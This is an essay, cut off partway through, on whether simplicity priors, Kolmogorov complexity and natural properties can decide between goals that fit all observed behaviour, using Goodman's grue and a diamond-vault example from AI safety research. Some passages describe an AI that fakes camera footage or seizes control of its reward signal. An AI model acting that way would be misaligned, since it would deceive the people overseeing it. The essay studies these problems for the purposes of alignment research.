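# Simplicity Priors and Natural Abstractions as Tiebreakers Between Coextensive Goals

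## What does it mean for two goals to be tied?

An agent's goal is what it acts to bring about. The agent may be a person, an animal or a computer program, and an observer usually has to infer its goal from behaviour alone. Behaviour quickly rules out most goals. A mouse that ignores the cheese in its maze probably does not want cheese. It may want water or the way out, and more watching will usually show which. Sometimes, though, two goals would lead to the same actions in every case that anyone has observed or could feasibly observe, so more watching does not help. Such goals are *coextensive*, though they may lead to very different actions in other cases.

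Scientists face the same problem, which philosophers call underdetermination, when the evidence fits more than one theory. They usually prefer the simpler theory, or the one that fits better with the rest of what they know. *Underdetermination and Theoretical Virtues* (Tulodziecki, 2025) examines how far such preferences can decide real cases. A *tiebreaker* between goals is likewise a reason other than fit to the evidence for preferring one coextensive goal to another. The main candidates are simplicity, which some writers define mathematically in terms of program length, and the claim that some concepts come naturally to any mind in the same environment.

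### The gem collector and the guarded diamond

Suppose a collector takes every green gem it finds and leaves every blue one. The obvious goal to ascribe to it is collecting green gems, but another candidate is collecting *grue* gems. The philosopher Nelson Goodman coined the word "grue" in the 1950s for a puzzle about induction. A gem is grue if it is green and somebody first observes it before a set date, say 1 January 2040, or if it is blue and nobody observes it before then. The original definition depends on when people first observe the thing, as Chart (1997) notes in *The New Riddle of Induction*, though some writers define grue as "green before the date, blue afterwards". Under the original definition, a green gem dug up in 2030 stays both green and grue after 2040. So the two goals agree about every gem that anyone sees before 2040 and disagree about every gem first seen later. From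 then on, a collector of green gems takes the new green ones, while a collector of grue gems takes the new blue ones.

The other example comes from the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety research organisation. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an AI system that runs the machinery of a vault holding a diamond. The system predicts what a camera will show after each possible course of action, and carries out the one whose predicted footage people would judge best. Suppose the diamond has been in the vault for years and the camera has shown it there throughout. The system may have the *outcome goal* that the diamond is in the vault, or it may instead have the *reading goal* that the camera shows the diamond. An outcome goal is about a state of the world, and a reading goal is about what a sensor reports. The two goals agree as long as the footage is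 accurate. They differ if somebody swaps the diamond for a fake or feeds the camera a recording, which is a failure under the outcome goal and a success under the reading goal. They also differ if the camera breaks while the diamond is still in the vault.

### Untested, out of reach, complete

Ties vary in how hard they are to break, depending on what could still distinguish the goals. The easiest to break is an *untested* tie, in which the goals differ in situations that someone could set up but nobody has.

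Amin and Singh (2016) give an example of tied goals in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring an agent's reward function, a numerical score for each state of the world, from what the agent does. Their agent lives in a small maze and always takes the shortest path to a square marked x. It may care only about x, or it may also get a smaller reward at another square, y, and pass through y whenever that doesn't lengthen the path. Nobody can tell which from its behavior in the original maze. When the experimenter moves the walls, the agent turns out to prefer y when y is at most 4 steps away and x is at least 11. Amin and Singh proved that an experimenter who can build any environment can recover the reward function to any chosen precision, with a number of experiments that grows only with the logarithm of the number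 of states. According to *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021), two suitably different environments are typically enough for agents whose choices contain a certain kind of randomness.

All such experiments leave one harmless ambiguity, the scale of the scores. Scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4 lead to the same choices everywhere as scores of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. They express the same preferences on different scales, so they do not count as rival goals.

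A tie is *out of reach* when the goals differ only in situations that no feasible intervention can create. For example, nobody in 2030 can show the collector a gem that people will first observe in 2040. Waiting will break the tie, but by then the collector will have started to act on whichever goal it has.

The diamond example begins as an untested tie. The owner can test it by removing the diamond, taping a photograph of it over the lens and seeing whether the system raises the alarm. Subtler tricks are harder to stage. Christiano and colleagues consider asking one person to devise tampering that would fool other people, and then using AI assistants to teach people as much as they can learn. Each step adds cases in which somebody knows the true answer, but still leaves room for a trick that exploits a fact no person has grasped. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes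 the kind of case that remains. In one world the diamond is safe, and in another it is gone and a hacked camera hides the theft, but the observations are identical. Nobody can label such a case correctly, so it can't serve as a test.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* describes an argument by Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin that two theories that are indistinguishable today may not stay so, because new instruments keep changing what people can observe. Some ties look more permanent. For example, general relativity permits universes with different overall shapes that no observer inside them could tell apart, even one who lived forever.

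No instrument would help with a *complete* tie, in which the rival goals predict the same behaviour everywhere. Such a tie seems impossible if we assume that agents pursue their goals well, but it is easy to construct without that assumption. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) splits an agent into a reward function R and a *planner* p, the procedure, rational or not, that turns a goal into behaviour. The agent's behaviour is then p(R). A gem collector that wants green gems and always picks the best available action will fill its bag with green gems in any maze, before and after 2040. So will one that hates green gems and always picks the worst available action. More generally, for any goal and any behaviour, some planner produces that behaviour from that goal.

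### Why the evidence leaves the odds alone

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, shows exactly where a tie leaves an observer. The *prior* is the probability that the observer gives a hypothesis before seeing the evidence, and the posterior is the probability afterwards. For two goals G₁ and G₂ and evidence E,

P(G₁ | E) / P(G₂ | E) = [P(G₁) / P(G₂)] × [P(E | G₁) / P(E | G₂)]

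The posterior odds between two goals equal the prior odds times the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable each goal makes the evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Likelihood Ratios, Likelihoodism, and the Law of Likelihood* stresses that the evidence affects the odds only through this ratio. When both goals make the evidence equally probable, the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change.

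In an invented example, an observer in 2030 watches a collector go through 20 gems, taking every green one and leaving every blue one. Beforehand, the observer thought the collector was probably tossing a coin for each gem, with a 9% chance that it wanted green gems and a 1% chance that it wanted grue ones. A collector with either goal sometimes slips, making the expected choice 95% of the time.

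| Hypothesis | Prior | Probability of the 20 moves | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tosses a coin | 90% | 0.00000095 | 0.002% |
| Wants green gems | 9% | 0.36 | 90% |
| Wants grue gems | 1% | 0.36 | 10% |

Twenty gems all but rule out the coin-tossing hypothesis, but they leave the odds of green against grue at 9 to 1, and so would twenty million. If the observer is still there in 2040 and the collector takes a newly found blue gem, that act is 19 times as probable under the grue goal as under the green one. The odds then move from 9 to 1 for green to 19 to 9 for grue, and a second such gem puts grue at about 98%. With a complete tie, no such gem ever turns up, and the odds between the two goals stay where the prior set them.

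So the choice between tied goals depends entirely on where the prior comes from. In the example it was a hunch. Writers who appeal to simplicity want something firmer, and they usually start from *description length*, the number of bits (zeros and ones) needed to state something in a given language. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of an object is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. That length depends on the computer, so the definition also needs a *reference machine*, the universal computer (or equivalently the programming language) used to measure it. The Solomonoff prior then weights each computable hypothesis by about 2 to the minus its program length, so every extra bit halves the weight. If the green goal takes 10 bits fewer to state than the grue goal, it starts about a thousand times as probable, and that ratio stays the same for as long as the tie lasts.

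That replaces the hunch with a calculation, but someone must first choose the machine. Armstrong and Mindermann note that one could design a language in which a favoured hypothesis is written as the single character 0 and all its rivals are extremely long.

### Angels, coffee and diamonds

In physics, a tie that no observation can break often doesn't matter. In *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, Armstrong proposes a joke theory in which tiny invisible angels push every particle around exactly as the equations of general relativity describe, so no experiment can distinguish the two theories. Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest theory, favours general relativity, but someone who ignored it would lose nothing in practice. An engineer who corrects a satellite's clock for gravity gets the same number from either theory.

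Goals differ from physical theories here because people may build a powerful system to pursue a goal, not just use it to make predictions. In an example from the discussion under Armstrong's post, somebody drinks coffee every morning. Perhaps they want coffee, or perhaps they would rather not drink it but cannot wake up otherwise. A third theory is that everyone wants heroin, because people who try it tend to want more, and that not trying it is a mistake. Given a suitable account of human error, all three theories fit the same behaviour, but a machine acting on the first would brew the coffee, on the second would wean the drinker off it, and on the third would deliver heroin.

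The diamond's owner is in a similar position. While the system cannot deceive the camera, the reading goal is as harmless as the angels. Once it can, a system with the reading goal may no longer keep the diamond safe, though one with the other goal still would. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) make the same point about reward signals in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*. People send an agent a large reward to tell it that something in the world pleases them, but the agent may conclude that they were pleased by the sending of the reward itself. "No observation can refute that", Cohen and colleagues write, and an agent that reached this conclusion would have an incentive to take control of the signal.

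### What the tiebreaker is for

People want ties broken for different reasons, and a tiebreaker that serves one purpose may be useless for another.

When the aim is to predict what an agent will do in new cases, complete ties do no harm because the rival goals lead to the same predictions. The trouble comes from ties that are untested or out of reach. Even knowing the agent's goal may not be enough to predict its choices. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) describes a hypothetical medical AI that chooses between two treatments to get the best average result. Its record fits two different *world models*, the internal models from which an agent predicts what it will observe. Under both, treatment A works for 60% of ordinary patients and treatment B for 40%. But the models differ for patients whose blood pressure is held fixed by a second drug.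 One puts the success rates at 80% for A and 20% for B, and the other at 40% for A and 80% for B. With the same goal, the AI would choose A for these patients under the first model and B under the second. A tiebreaker for prediction therefore has to rank beliefs as well as goals.

Complete ties matter a great deal when we want to say what the goal *is*. Anyone who wants a machine to serve a person's preferences, for example, has to settle on one reading of them. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that there is always a fact about which reading is correct. A tennis player might want to win the match or to win it by a certain margin, and a mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to hunger. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector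 for AIs* (2025) likewise raises the possibility that several attributions of beliefs and goals fit an AI system equally well, with no fact about which is correct. If so, choosing the simplest attribution is a convention, possibly a useful one, rather than a way to discover the real goal.

Looking inside the agent could in principle separate goals that its behaviour leaves tied. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) probes a model's internal states for information relevant to its goal, as well as observing its behaviour. But Rajcic and Søgaard argue that the same problem arises with internal states, since a probe must still distinguish a goal from a slightly more specific version of it.

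A developer also wants to know which goal a course of training will produce. Christiano and colleagues ask this about the part of the vault system that answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. One version would report what is true according to the system's own model. Another would report what a person watching the footage would believe. If the people who label the training examples make no mistakes, both versions answer every one correctly, and Christiano and colleagues write that it is not obvious which one gradient descent, the usual training procedure, would find. The answer depends on the learner's *inductive bias*, its tendency to prefer some of the functions that fit its training data over others. An observer's prior does not change that bias, so the diamond's owner may have excellent grounds for thinking the outcome goal simpler and still end up with a system that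 guards the picture.

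## Is green simpler than grue?

In English, "collect green gems" takes three words, while spelling out the grue goal takes a dozen or more. An observer who gives shorter goals more weight would therefore start with a strong preference for green. Goodman's riddle shows that much of this preference comes from the observer's choice of English.

### The riddle

Goodman first published the puzzle in a 1946 article and gave it its standard form in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). He started from David Hume's problem that past regularities do not by themselves justify predictions about the future. Goodman accepted this and pointed out that people extend only some regularities to new cases. If one piece of copper conducts electricity, we expect the next piece to conduct it too, but if one man in a room is a third son, we don't expect the other men there to be third sons. Goodman called a predicate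 (a word or phrase that applies to some things and not to others) *projectible* if its past instances support predictions about new ones. His "new riddle of induction" is to say which predicates are projectible.

Goodman's own example was emeralds. Every green emerald seen so far is also grue, so the same stones support "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, although the two generalisations conflict about emeralds first seen after the date. A predicate that switched to red instead of blue would fit the stones just as well.

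The rival claims about emeralds concern the colours of stones that nobody has seen, while the gem collector's rival goals concern which stones it will take. A mineralogist could know the colour of every gem still in the ground without knowing which ones the collector will pick up in 2040. Reasons to think that nature is regular are therefore not automatically reasons to think that an agent's goal is regular.

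### The same length in both directions

Most people first reply that grue is a contrived word, since its definition mentions a date and combines two colours. Goodman answered by introducing a partner for it, *bleen*.

| When somebody first observes the gem | Green gem | Blue gem |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2040 | grue | bleen |
| In 2040 or later, or never | bleen | grue |

An English speaker would define the two new words like this:

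- Grue: green if first observed before 2040, otherwise blue.
- Bleen: blue if first observed before 2040, otherwise green.

Somebody who grew up with grue and bleen, and had to learn our colour words as an adult, would read the same table the other way:

- Green: grue if first observed before 2040, otherwise bleen.
- Blue: bleen if first observed before 2040, otherwise grue.

All four definitions have the same form and the same number of words. For the second speaker, green is the contrived word, the one whose definition includes a date.

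A little arithmetic shows that this is no accident of phrasing. Let *c* be 0 for a green gem and 1 for a blue one. Let *d* be 0 if somebody first observes the gem before 2040 and 1 otherwise. Let *g* be 0 for grue and 1 for bleen. Then the table amounts to

g = c + d (mod 2),

where "mod 2" means keeping only the remainder after division by 2. Adding *d* to both sides gives c = g + d (mod 2), because *d* + *d* is either 0 or 2 and leaves no remainder. The operation that turns colours into grue and bleen is the same one that turns them back, so neither direction can be the longer one.

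For the collector, the green goal is shorter to describe in one language and the grue goal is shorter in the other. If the clause about the date adds ten bits, an observer whose basic word is "green" starts at about a thousand to one in favour of the green goal, while an observer whose basic word is "grue" starts with the same odds in favour of the grue goal. Neither observer's odds change before 2040, because the two goals predict the same behaviour until then. The Solomonoff prior has the same problem, because it depends on the choice of universal machine.

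### One symbol for any theory

Scorzato (2025), in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction*, shows that the trick behind grue applies well beyond dates. Einstein described the aim of science as covering the most facts with the fewest hypotheses, and Scorzato asks how to count the hypotheses.

We can rewrite two of Newton's laws, F = ma and F = GMm/r², as F − ma = 0 and F − GMm/r² = 0. If we define Ξ as the sum of the squares of the two left-hand sides, then Ξ is zero exactly when both laws hold, because squares are never negative. We can then write the whole theory as "Ξ = 0". We can also include a statement that is not an equation by defining a quantity that is 0 when the statement is true and nonzero when it is false. Since this works for any theory, every theory can have a formulation of the same minimal length.

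The philosopher David Lewis had described a version of this in words in *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983). For any system of claims, he introduces a predicate F that applies to all and only the things in worlds where the system is true. The system then needs just one axiom, "everything is F". Lewis was trying to define laws of nature as the regularities in the system that best combines simplicity and strength, and he saw that this predicate would ruin the definition. If any system can be made this simple, the best system may as well include every truth, and every regularity becomes a law.

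Counting something other than words, such as kinds of entity or ad hoc assumptions, doesn't help much. A theory can lump all its kinds into one, and "Ξ = 0" counts as a single assumption. Goals are just as easy to compress. If an agent wants green gems on weekdays and blue ones at weekends, a language with the word "Ξ-gems" for what it wants can state its goal as briefly as any other, so length can rank goals only after somebody has said which words count as basic.

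### How much the vocabulary can matter

Complexity theory, the study of how much time, memory or description different problems need, suggests that the choice of basic concepts has a limited effect on simplicity. It separates that choice from how we measure complexity afterward, and in particular from how fast descriptions grow as problems get bigger. A grue speaker writing a ten-thousand-word manual on sorting gems doesn't need to write "grue if first observed before 2040, otherwise bleen" every time green comes up. The manual can define green on the first page and use the word from then on, which adds about a dozen words. A programmer whose language offered 17x − y − x² + 2xy instead of multiplication would likewise define multiplication once and reuse it.

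Some languages differ in what they can express, and a few definitions will not close the gap. A person who has never learned differential equations can use Newton's mechanics only through enormous tables of ready-made solutions, and may find it no simpler than Ptolemy's system of circles upon circles. Grue and green do not differ in this way, because each is easy to define from the other.

For large problems, then, the choice between green and grue hardly matters, but it does matter when two goals are tied. The goals differ in only one clause, so the dozen words that would be negligible in a long manual determine which goal counts as simpler. Complexity theory gives us good reason not to worry about grue in general, but it doesn't help with the collector, where we still need a reason for starting with green.

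### Past use and inherited similarity

Goodman's own reason for preferring "green" was *entrenchment*. People have used "green" in many predictions, but "grue" only in philosophical examples. When two generalisations fit the evidence but conflict, Goodman recommended the one whose predicates have the longer record of use.

Goodman's rule has to rely on which word people have used in predictions, because success can't separate "green" from "grue". Every prediction about green things that came true before 2040 would also have come true with "grue" in place of "green". People actually made those predictions with "green", so the rule favours green. If our ancestors had spoken of grue and bleen, it would favour grue.

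A 1965 article, *Nelson Goodman's Entrenchment Theory*, argued that the theory did not adequately solve the riddle. Scorzato complains that nobody has said how to count past uses. A test repeated at home a thousand times a day could outweigh a particle physics experiment at CERN that took twenty years to prepare. The rule also seems to favour an old, heavily patched theory over a new one that is simple and accurate.

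Entrenchment has a further problem when applied to goals, because the record of past use is ours, not the collector's. That record may explain why we *describe* the collector as wanting green gems, but it doesn't bear on what the collector wants unless the collector learned its concepts from us. The collector's own history doesn't help either, because an internal signal that has come on for every green gem so far has also come on for every grue one.

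In *Natural Kinds*, the philosopher W. V. Quine (1969) connects the riddle with something older than language, an "innate flair" that people have for natural kinds, meaning groups of things that belong together. Two green emeralds strike us as more alike than a green one and a blue one, even if the second pair are both grue. We expect like things to behave alike, so we project green. Quine appealed to natural selection to explain why this sense of likeness should work. In a passage reproduced in Evolving Thoughts' *Evolution Quotes* (2012), he calls it "one of man's animal endowments" and presumes that it evolved because it led to reasonably good predictions.

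Natural selection, however, has acted only on the past. An animal born with a sense of grue-likeness would have found the same food and avoided the same predators as one with a sense of green-likeness, and would go on doing so until the end of 2039. A defender of Quine could reply that the grue-sensing animal would need some way of tracking dates, and that evolution tends not to produce organs that bring no benefit. A sense of green-likeness needs less machinery, at least in creatures whose eyes respond to light and not to the date. This seems to explain why animals like us ended up with green, but it doesn't show that green will go on working.

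Similarity is also hard to define. By one definition, a set is a kind if every outsider is less similar to at least one member than the members are to one another. Goodman objected that the set of red round things, red wooden things and round wooden things would pass this test, though nobody would call it a kind. Quine accepted that similarity had no settled scientific definition. He thought people's sense of similarity changes as they grow up, and that science eventually replaces it with standards taken from theory.

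Our inherited sense of similarity is a reasonable guide to the goals of creatures that share enough of our ancestry. If another person or a crow collects green things, we can guess that green things look alike to them too. We share no ancestry with a neural network, and which things it treats as similar may depend on how its designers encoded its inputs.

### Lewis's natural properties

Lewis placed the difference between green and grue in the world, not in the observer. On his view, every set of actual and possible things has a corresponding property, that of belonging to the set (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *The Natural/Non-Natural Distinction*). Grue is therefore a property, just as green is. But only a few properties are perfectly natural, and the rest are natural to varying degrees. Unit electric charge is perfectly natural, green is less natural, and grue is less natural than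 green.

Lewis requires the axioms of competing systems to use only words for perfectly natural properties before he compares the systems' simplicity. This rules out the one-axiom theory and "Ξ = 0". He admits that nobody has yet said what the simplicity of a formulation is, but he thinks the problem is now merely difficult rather than insoluble.

Lewis also applied the idea directly to beliefs and desires. He describes an agent by the probability and value it assigns to each possible world, and calls two worlds equivalent if the agent has the same evidence and behaves the same way in both. Exchanging the probabilities and values of equivalent worlds makes no difference to what the agent should do. For example, the diamond may be safe in one world, while in an equivalent world a thief has replaced it and faked the footage perfectly. On the sensible reading, the vault system gives the first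 world a probability of 99% and a value of 1, and the second a probability of 1% and a value of 0. Exchanging these gives a system that is nearly certain the diamond is gone and values that outcome. The expected value is 0.99 on both readings, and the actions are the same. The two readings are completely tied, as are the lover of green gems and the incompetent hater of them, except that here the compensating error is in the agent's beliefs rather than its planning.

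To break such ties, Lewis adds a principle of charity, under which we should interpret agents as having beliefs and desires that are reasonable given the lives they have led. He uses natural properties to decide what is reasonable. We should take people to expect green emeralds rather than grue ones, and to want a long life rather than one that is long unless they were born on a Monday, in which case it lasts an even number of weeks. Lewis calls "quaddition", an invented operation that agrees with addition for small numbers and gives 5 for large ones, "worse by a disjunction", so we should take someone doing sums to intend addition instead.

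If Lewis is right about the world, green is more natural than grue for any mind, a stronger claim than Goodman or Quine could make. Philosophers disagree about whether he is right. *No Work For a Theory of Universals* proposes to rework his accounts of laws, reference and so on without perfectly natural properties. Lewis says physicists discover which properties are natural along with the laws in which they appear. But physicists choose between laws partly for their simplicity, and the evidence before 2040 fits some grue-like laws as well as the usual ones. Lewis never claimed to have solved Goodman's riddle with natural properties. *Naturalness and Projectibility* finds the omission striking, since he used natural properties for so many other purposes, and suggests that he thought the solution either too obvious to mention or wrong.

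Naturalness is a weaker tiebreaker for goals than it first appears. Lewis's test of fit covers how an agent would behave at other times and in other circumstances, as well as what it has done so far. By that test, a collector that would take blue gems in 2040 already differs from one that would take green ones, even though nobody can see the difference yet, and naturalness doesn't change what either would do. It can settle what to call the goal when every possible act fits both descriptions. When the descriptions differ only over acts we can't yet observe, it offers only a presumption that agents tend to want natural things. Lewis acknowledges that this presumption can be defeated, and that a person could decide to quadd just to tease philosophers. His standard of a reasonable desire is also a human one, and his argument gives no reason to think that a process very different from a human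 life would produce agents who meet it.

### From convex regions to direct measurement

The cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors proposed in 1990 that green and grue differ in shape. He represents concepts as regions in a space whose dimensions are qualities such as hue and time. On his account, a natural property occupies a *convex* region, meaning that anything between two of its members is also a member.

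If green covers wavelengths from 495 to 570 nanometres and blue covers 450 to 495, then a 540-nanometre gem first seen in 2030 is grue, and so is a 470-nanometre gem first seen in 2060. A gem halfway between them, at 505 nanometres and first seen in 2045, is green but first seen after grue's cutoff date, so it is bleen. Grue therefore has a gap, while green is a single band across all dates.

The argument depends on the choice of axes. On a chart with a grue-bleen axis in place of hue, grue forms the straight band and green has the gap. So the argument works only for minds that already share our dimensions. Scorzato adds that requiring convexity is too strong, because good theories use concepts, such as the wave function of a quark, that nobody can measure and that have no obvious shape. Scorzato also finds the requirement too weak, because one can build a terrible theory entirely from convex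 properties by taking a crude rule and adding a long list of exceptions.

Convexity is a poor guide to goals in any case. Many people like coffee hot or iced but not lukewarm. This preference is easy to understand, but it isn't convex because it leaves out the middle of the temperature scale.

Scorzato keeps convexity but confines it to measurement. A scientific model, in this account, has to list the basic quantities that it takes to be directly measurable, and how precisely. A single direct measurement always gives a central value and a convex range of error around it. A thermometer may read 20 degrees, give or take one. If the result is "either about 20 or about 30", then somebody has combined several measurements or worked the answer out from something else. Two formulations count as equivalent only if they are logically equivalent *and* allow the same measurements with the same precision.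 The complexity of a model M is then the length of its assumptions P in the shortest equivalent formulation M′, in whatever language:

C(M) = min length[P(M′)], over all M′ equivalent to M.

"Ξ = 0" is no longer automatically the simplest formulation. An ordinary measurement, translated into a value of Ξ, might not still have a convex range of error, and if it doesn't, "Ξ = 0" is not an equivalent formulation.

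Grue fails for the same reason. Suppose someone first sees a gem within a minute of midnight as 2040 begins, with a clock accurate only to the minute and an instrument that shows green. In terms of colour and time, the result is one small box. In terms of grue and bleen, it splits in two, because the gem is grue if it was seen before midnight and bleen if it was seen after. A single box covering both pieces would include possibilities that the measurement ruled out, such as a blue gem before midnight. A box around only one piece would imply more precision than the clock has.

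Imagining an instrument that detects grue directly does not make grue as simple as green. Goodman could simply decide to treat grue as basic, but Scorzato points out that nobody can decide what is measurable. A precise grue detector would need new laws of electrodynamics and at least one new observable quantity. The theory would also still need the existing colour detectors, because other objects stay green through the change of date and it has to describe them too. The grue theory is therefore longer because it needs extra symbols, not because it is written in English.

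Scorzato gives another reason that applies long after 2040. Nobody can tell whether a green gem is grue without knowing when somebody first saw it, and people rarely keep such records. The same problem defeats a joke conspiracy theory that the German city of Bielefeld does not exist. Its supporters could hide their assumption, that everyone who claims to have lived there is lying, by speaking of "Ξ-people" instead of people, but then everyone who ever ran a survey would need to have asked the respondents about Bielefeld.

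This is probably the best of the replies, because it gives green an advantage that doesn't depend on anyone's language, history or eyesight. It should hold for any mind that uses instruments under our laws of physics. But the evidence for those laws also dates from before 2040, so a determined sceptic can raise the same riddle about electrodynamics. Scorzato also may not have closed every loophole. A model's assumptions have to include its rules of logic, which must themselves be written in some language, and someone could perhaps hide a good deal in them by choosing a perverse enough one. Scorzato aims to describe how scientists choose between theories, not to show that green emeralds are more *likely*, and explicitly declines to justify those choices by future success. An observer who wants to know what the collector will do in 2040 needs that justification.

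### From gems to the diamond

The two goals require the collector to measure different things. A collector that wants green gems needs only a colour sensor. To pursue grue gems, it also needs to know the date and, for any gem it finds after 2040, whether somebody saw that gem earlier. A machine with no clock and no access to records cannot reliably do this, whatever language we use to describe it. That is a good reason to expect it to keep taking green gems. But this argument depends on the machine lacking that equipment, and most computers have clocks.

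In the diamond case, the vault system receives footage. "The camera shows the diamond" describes what the system measures directly, whereas "the diamond is in the vault" requires further assumptions about lenses, light and the absence of thieves. According to Scorzato, grue is at a disadvantage because it needs an additional step to define. If we measure from the camera, the outcome goal needs the additional step. Anyone who prefers green to grue because green is easier to measure should, for the same reason, lean towards the reading goal.

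Lewis's account of naturalness favours the goal of having a real diamond over the goal of having the camera show one. He thinks a cat is easier to refer to than a cat-shaped region of air behind it, because the density and chemical make-up of matter change abruptly where the cat ends, as they do at the edges of a diamond. "Whatever makes the camera show a diamond" covers a real stone, a glass copy, a photograph and a hacked cable, which share hardly any natural properties. Quine's account, based on similarity, could favour either goal, because a glass copy is similar to a diamond to the untrained eye but not to a chemist.

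So although the grounds all favour green over grue, some favour the diamond and others favour its picture. Even measurement can favour either one, depending on who is measuring. The owner can open the vault and test the stone, but the system has only the camera.

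## Can a universal prior do without a choice of language?

A preference for short descriptions favours green in English and grue in the language of Goodman's imaginary speaker. Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of the mathematical theory of program length, wanted a theory of inductive reasoning that would work for any subject matter. According to the memorial article *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009*, he published the basic ideas in November 1960 to get around serious problems with applying Bayes' rule. Rathmanner and Hutter argued in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) that he had essentially solved the problem of induction. If he had, an observer of the gem collector would not need to worry about which words count as basic.

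### Programs by coin toss

Imagine feeding a universal machine U with random bits, one coin toss after another, and watching what it prints. The Solomonoff prior of a string x is the chance that the output begins with x:

M(x) = Σ 2^−ℓ(p), summed over every minimal program p that makes U print a string beginning with x.

Here ℓ(p) is the length of p in bits, and "minimal" means that no shorter initial segment of p produces the required output. Short programs are the most probable, so they contribute most of the sum.

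In *Law without law*, Müller (2019) compares a million zeros, the first million binary digits of π, and the results of a thousand coin tosses. The first two strings are a thousand times longer than the third, but short programs can print them. The tosses have no pattern, so a program that prints them more or less has to list them, and random typing would almost never produce that program.

We predict the next bit b after x by dividing M(xb) by M(x). Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, illustrates this with a run of zeros. A two-line Python program prints zeros forever. A program that prints ten zeros and then ones also needs a counter, so it is longer. After ten zeros, the shorter program makes another zero look likely.

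For goals it is easier to weight each computable hypothesis h directly by 2^−K(h), where K(h) is its Kolmogorov complexity. The two versions of the prior agree up to a constant factor. For the collector, a hypothesis can be a program that receives the gems one by one and prints "take" or "leave" for each.

### The price of a translator

All these lengths depend on U. Solomonoff's answer to this problem was the *invariance theorem*, which has a short proof.

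Let V be another universal machine. Since U can imitate any machine, some program t makes U behave exactly like V. Whatever program we put after t, U does what V would have done with that program alone. So t works as a translator. Now take the shortest program for h on V and put t in front of it. The result is a program for h on U, though perhaps not the shortest one. If t is a bits long, then

K_U(h) ≤ K_V(h) + a.

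V can also simulate U with a translator of b bits, so K_V(h) ≤ K_U(h) + b. Neither translator depends on h, so K_U(h) and K_V(h) differ by at most a fixed number of bits for every h, however long the data grow.

That is reassuring for a string of a billion bits. A tie, however, depends on the difference between two lengths, and this difference may be small. Suppose that on U the grue goal takes G bits more than the green goal. On V, the grue goal may be up to a bits shorter than it was on U, and the green goal up to b bits longer. So

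gap on V ≥ G − (a + b).

Green is certain to keep its lead on V only if G is greater than a + b, the total number of bits U and V need to imitate each other. If each needs 300 bits, the theorem guarantees the lead only for gaps of more than 600 bits. With a smaller gap, green may still keep its lead, but one has to check. For the lead to be certain on every machine in a set, the gap on U has to exceed the largest such total between U and any other member. Across all universal machines, these totals have no upper limit, so no gap is large enough to guarantee the lead on all of them.

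Müller (2010), in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, shows how much a string's probability can depend on the choice of machine. If s is the result of a million coin tosses, an ordinary machine gives it a probability of about 2 to the minus one million. A second machine can be built that prints s if its input begins with 0. If the input begins with 1, the second machine drops the 1 and runs the rest as the ordinary machine would. This machine is also universal, and it gives s a probability of more than one half.

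### What a switch costs

The bits are easier to count if the grue collector switches at a particular gem instead of a particular date. It takes green gems and leaves blue ones up to gem number 1,000,000, and does the reverse afterwards. Its program is the green collector's program plus an instruction to reverse the moves after that gem. The number 1,000,000 has 20 binary digits, so on an ordinary machine, where counting and reversing take few bits, the grue program is about 20 bits longer. Since 2^20 is 1,048,576, the prior makes the green goal about a million times as probable.

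This estimate could be too low, because a machine that reads one long stream of bits also needs a way to detect where the number ends. Lang (2025), in *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity*, describes a standard code that marks the end. For a number of this size, it adds roughly ten bits, which would raise the odds to about a billion to one. The estimate could also be too high, because a million is a round number. A machine with an instruction for powers can store it as 10 to the 6th, which takes seven binary digits plus the instruction, while 743,918 has no such shortcut.

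Müller's *Law without law* gives the general rule that after n identical bits, the prior probability that the next one will be different is about 2^−K(n), where K(n) is the complexity of n. For most n this is around 1/n, but it is much higher when n is easy to describe, as some astronomically large numbers are. An observer with this prior would think a change more likely at gem 1,000,000 than at gem 743,918. The same applies to the original grue date. The first moment of 2040 has a short description on a machine with a built-in calendar, but a machine that only counts seconds from some arbitrary start would need about 30 bits to pick it out from the roughly 1.3 billion seconds in forty years.

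The million-to-one odds also apply to only one particular switch. There are a million possible switching points up to gem 1,000,000, and at 20 bits each their combined weight would nearly equal that of the green goal. The extra bits that mark the end of each number keep the total lower. Each green gem the collector takes rules out another early switch, and Müller proves that the chance of any later break shrinks towards zero as the record grows, though it never reaches zero and the observer can't make it shrink faster.

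### The same goals on a grue machine

Let W be the ordinary machine U with a device attached to its output. The device passes on the first million moves unchanged and reverses every later one, so that "take" becomes "leave" and "leave" becomes "take".

If we run the green collector's program on W, we get a collector that switches after gem 1,000,000. If we run the grue collector's program, the device undoes the switch and we get a collector that always takes green gems. The two goals have swapped programs, so on W the green goal's program is 20 bits longer.

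A cruder machine, R, follows the pattern of Müller's example. It produces the grue collector if its input begins with 0, and otherwise drops the first bit and behaves like U. If the green program takes 30 bits on U, the three machines compare like this:

| Machine | Green goal | Grue goal | Starting odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| U (ordinary) | 30 bits | 50 bits | about a million to 1 for green |
| W (reverses later moves) | 50 bits | 30 bits | about a million to 1 for grue |
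| R (grue built in) | 31 bits | 1 bit | about a billion to 1 for grue |

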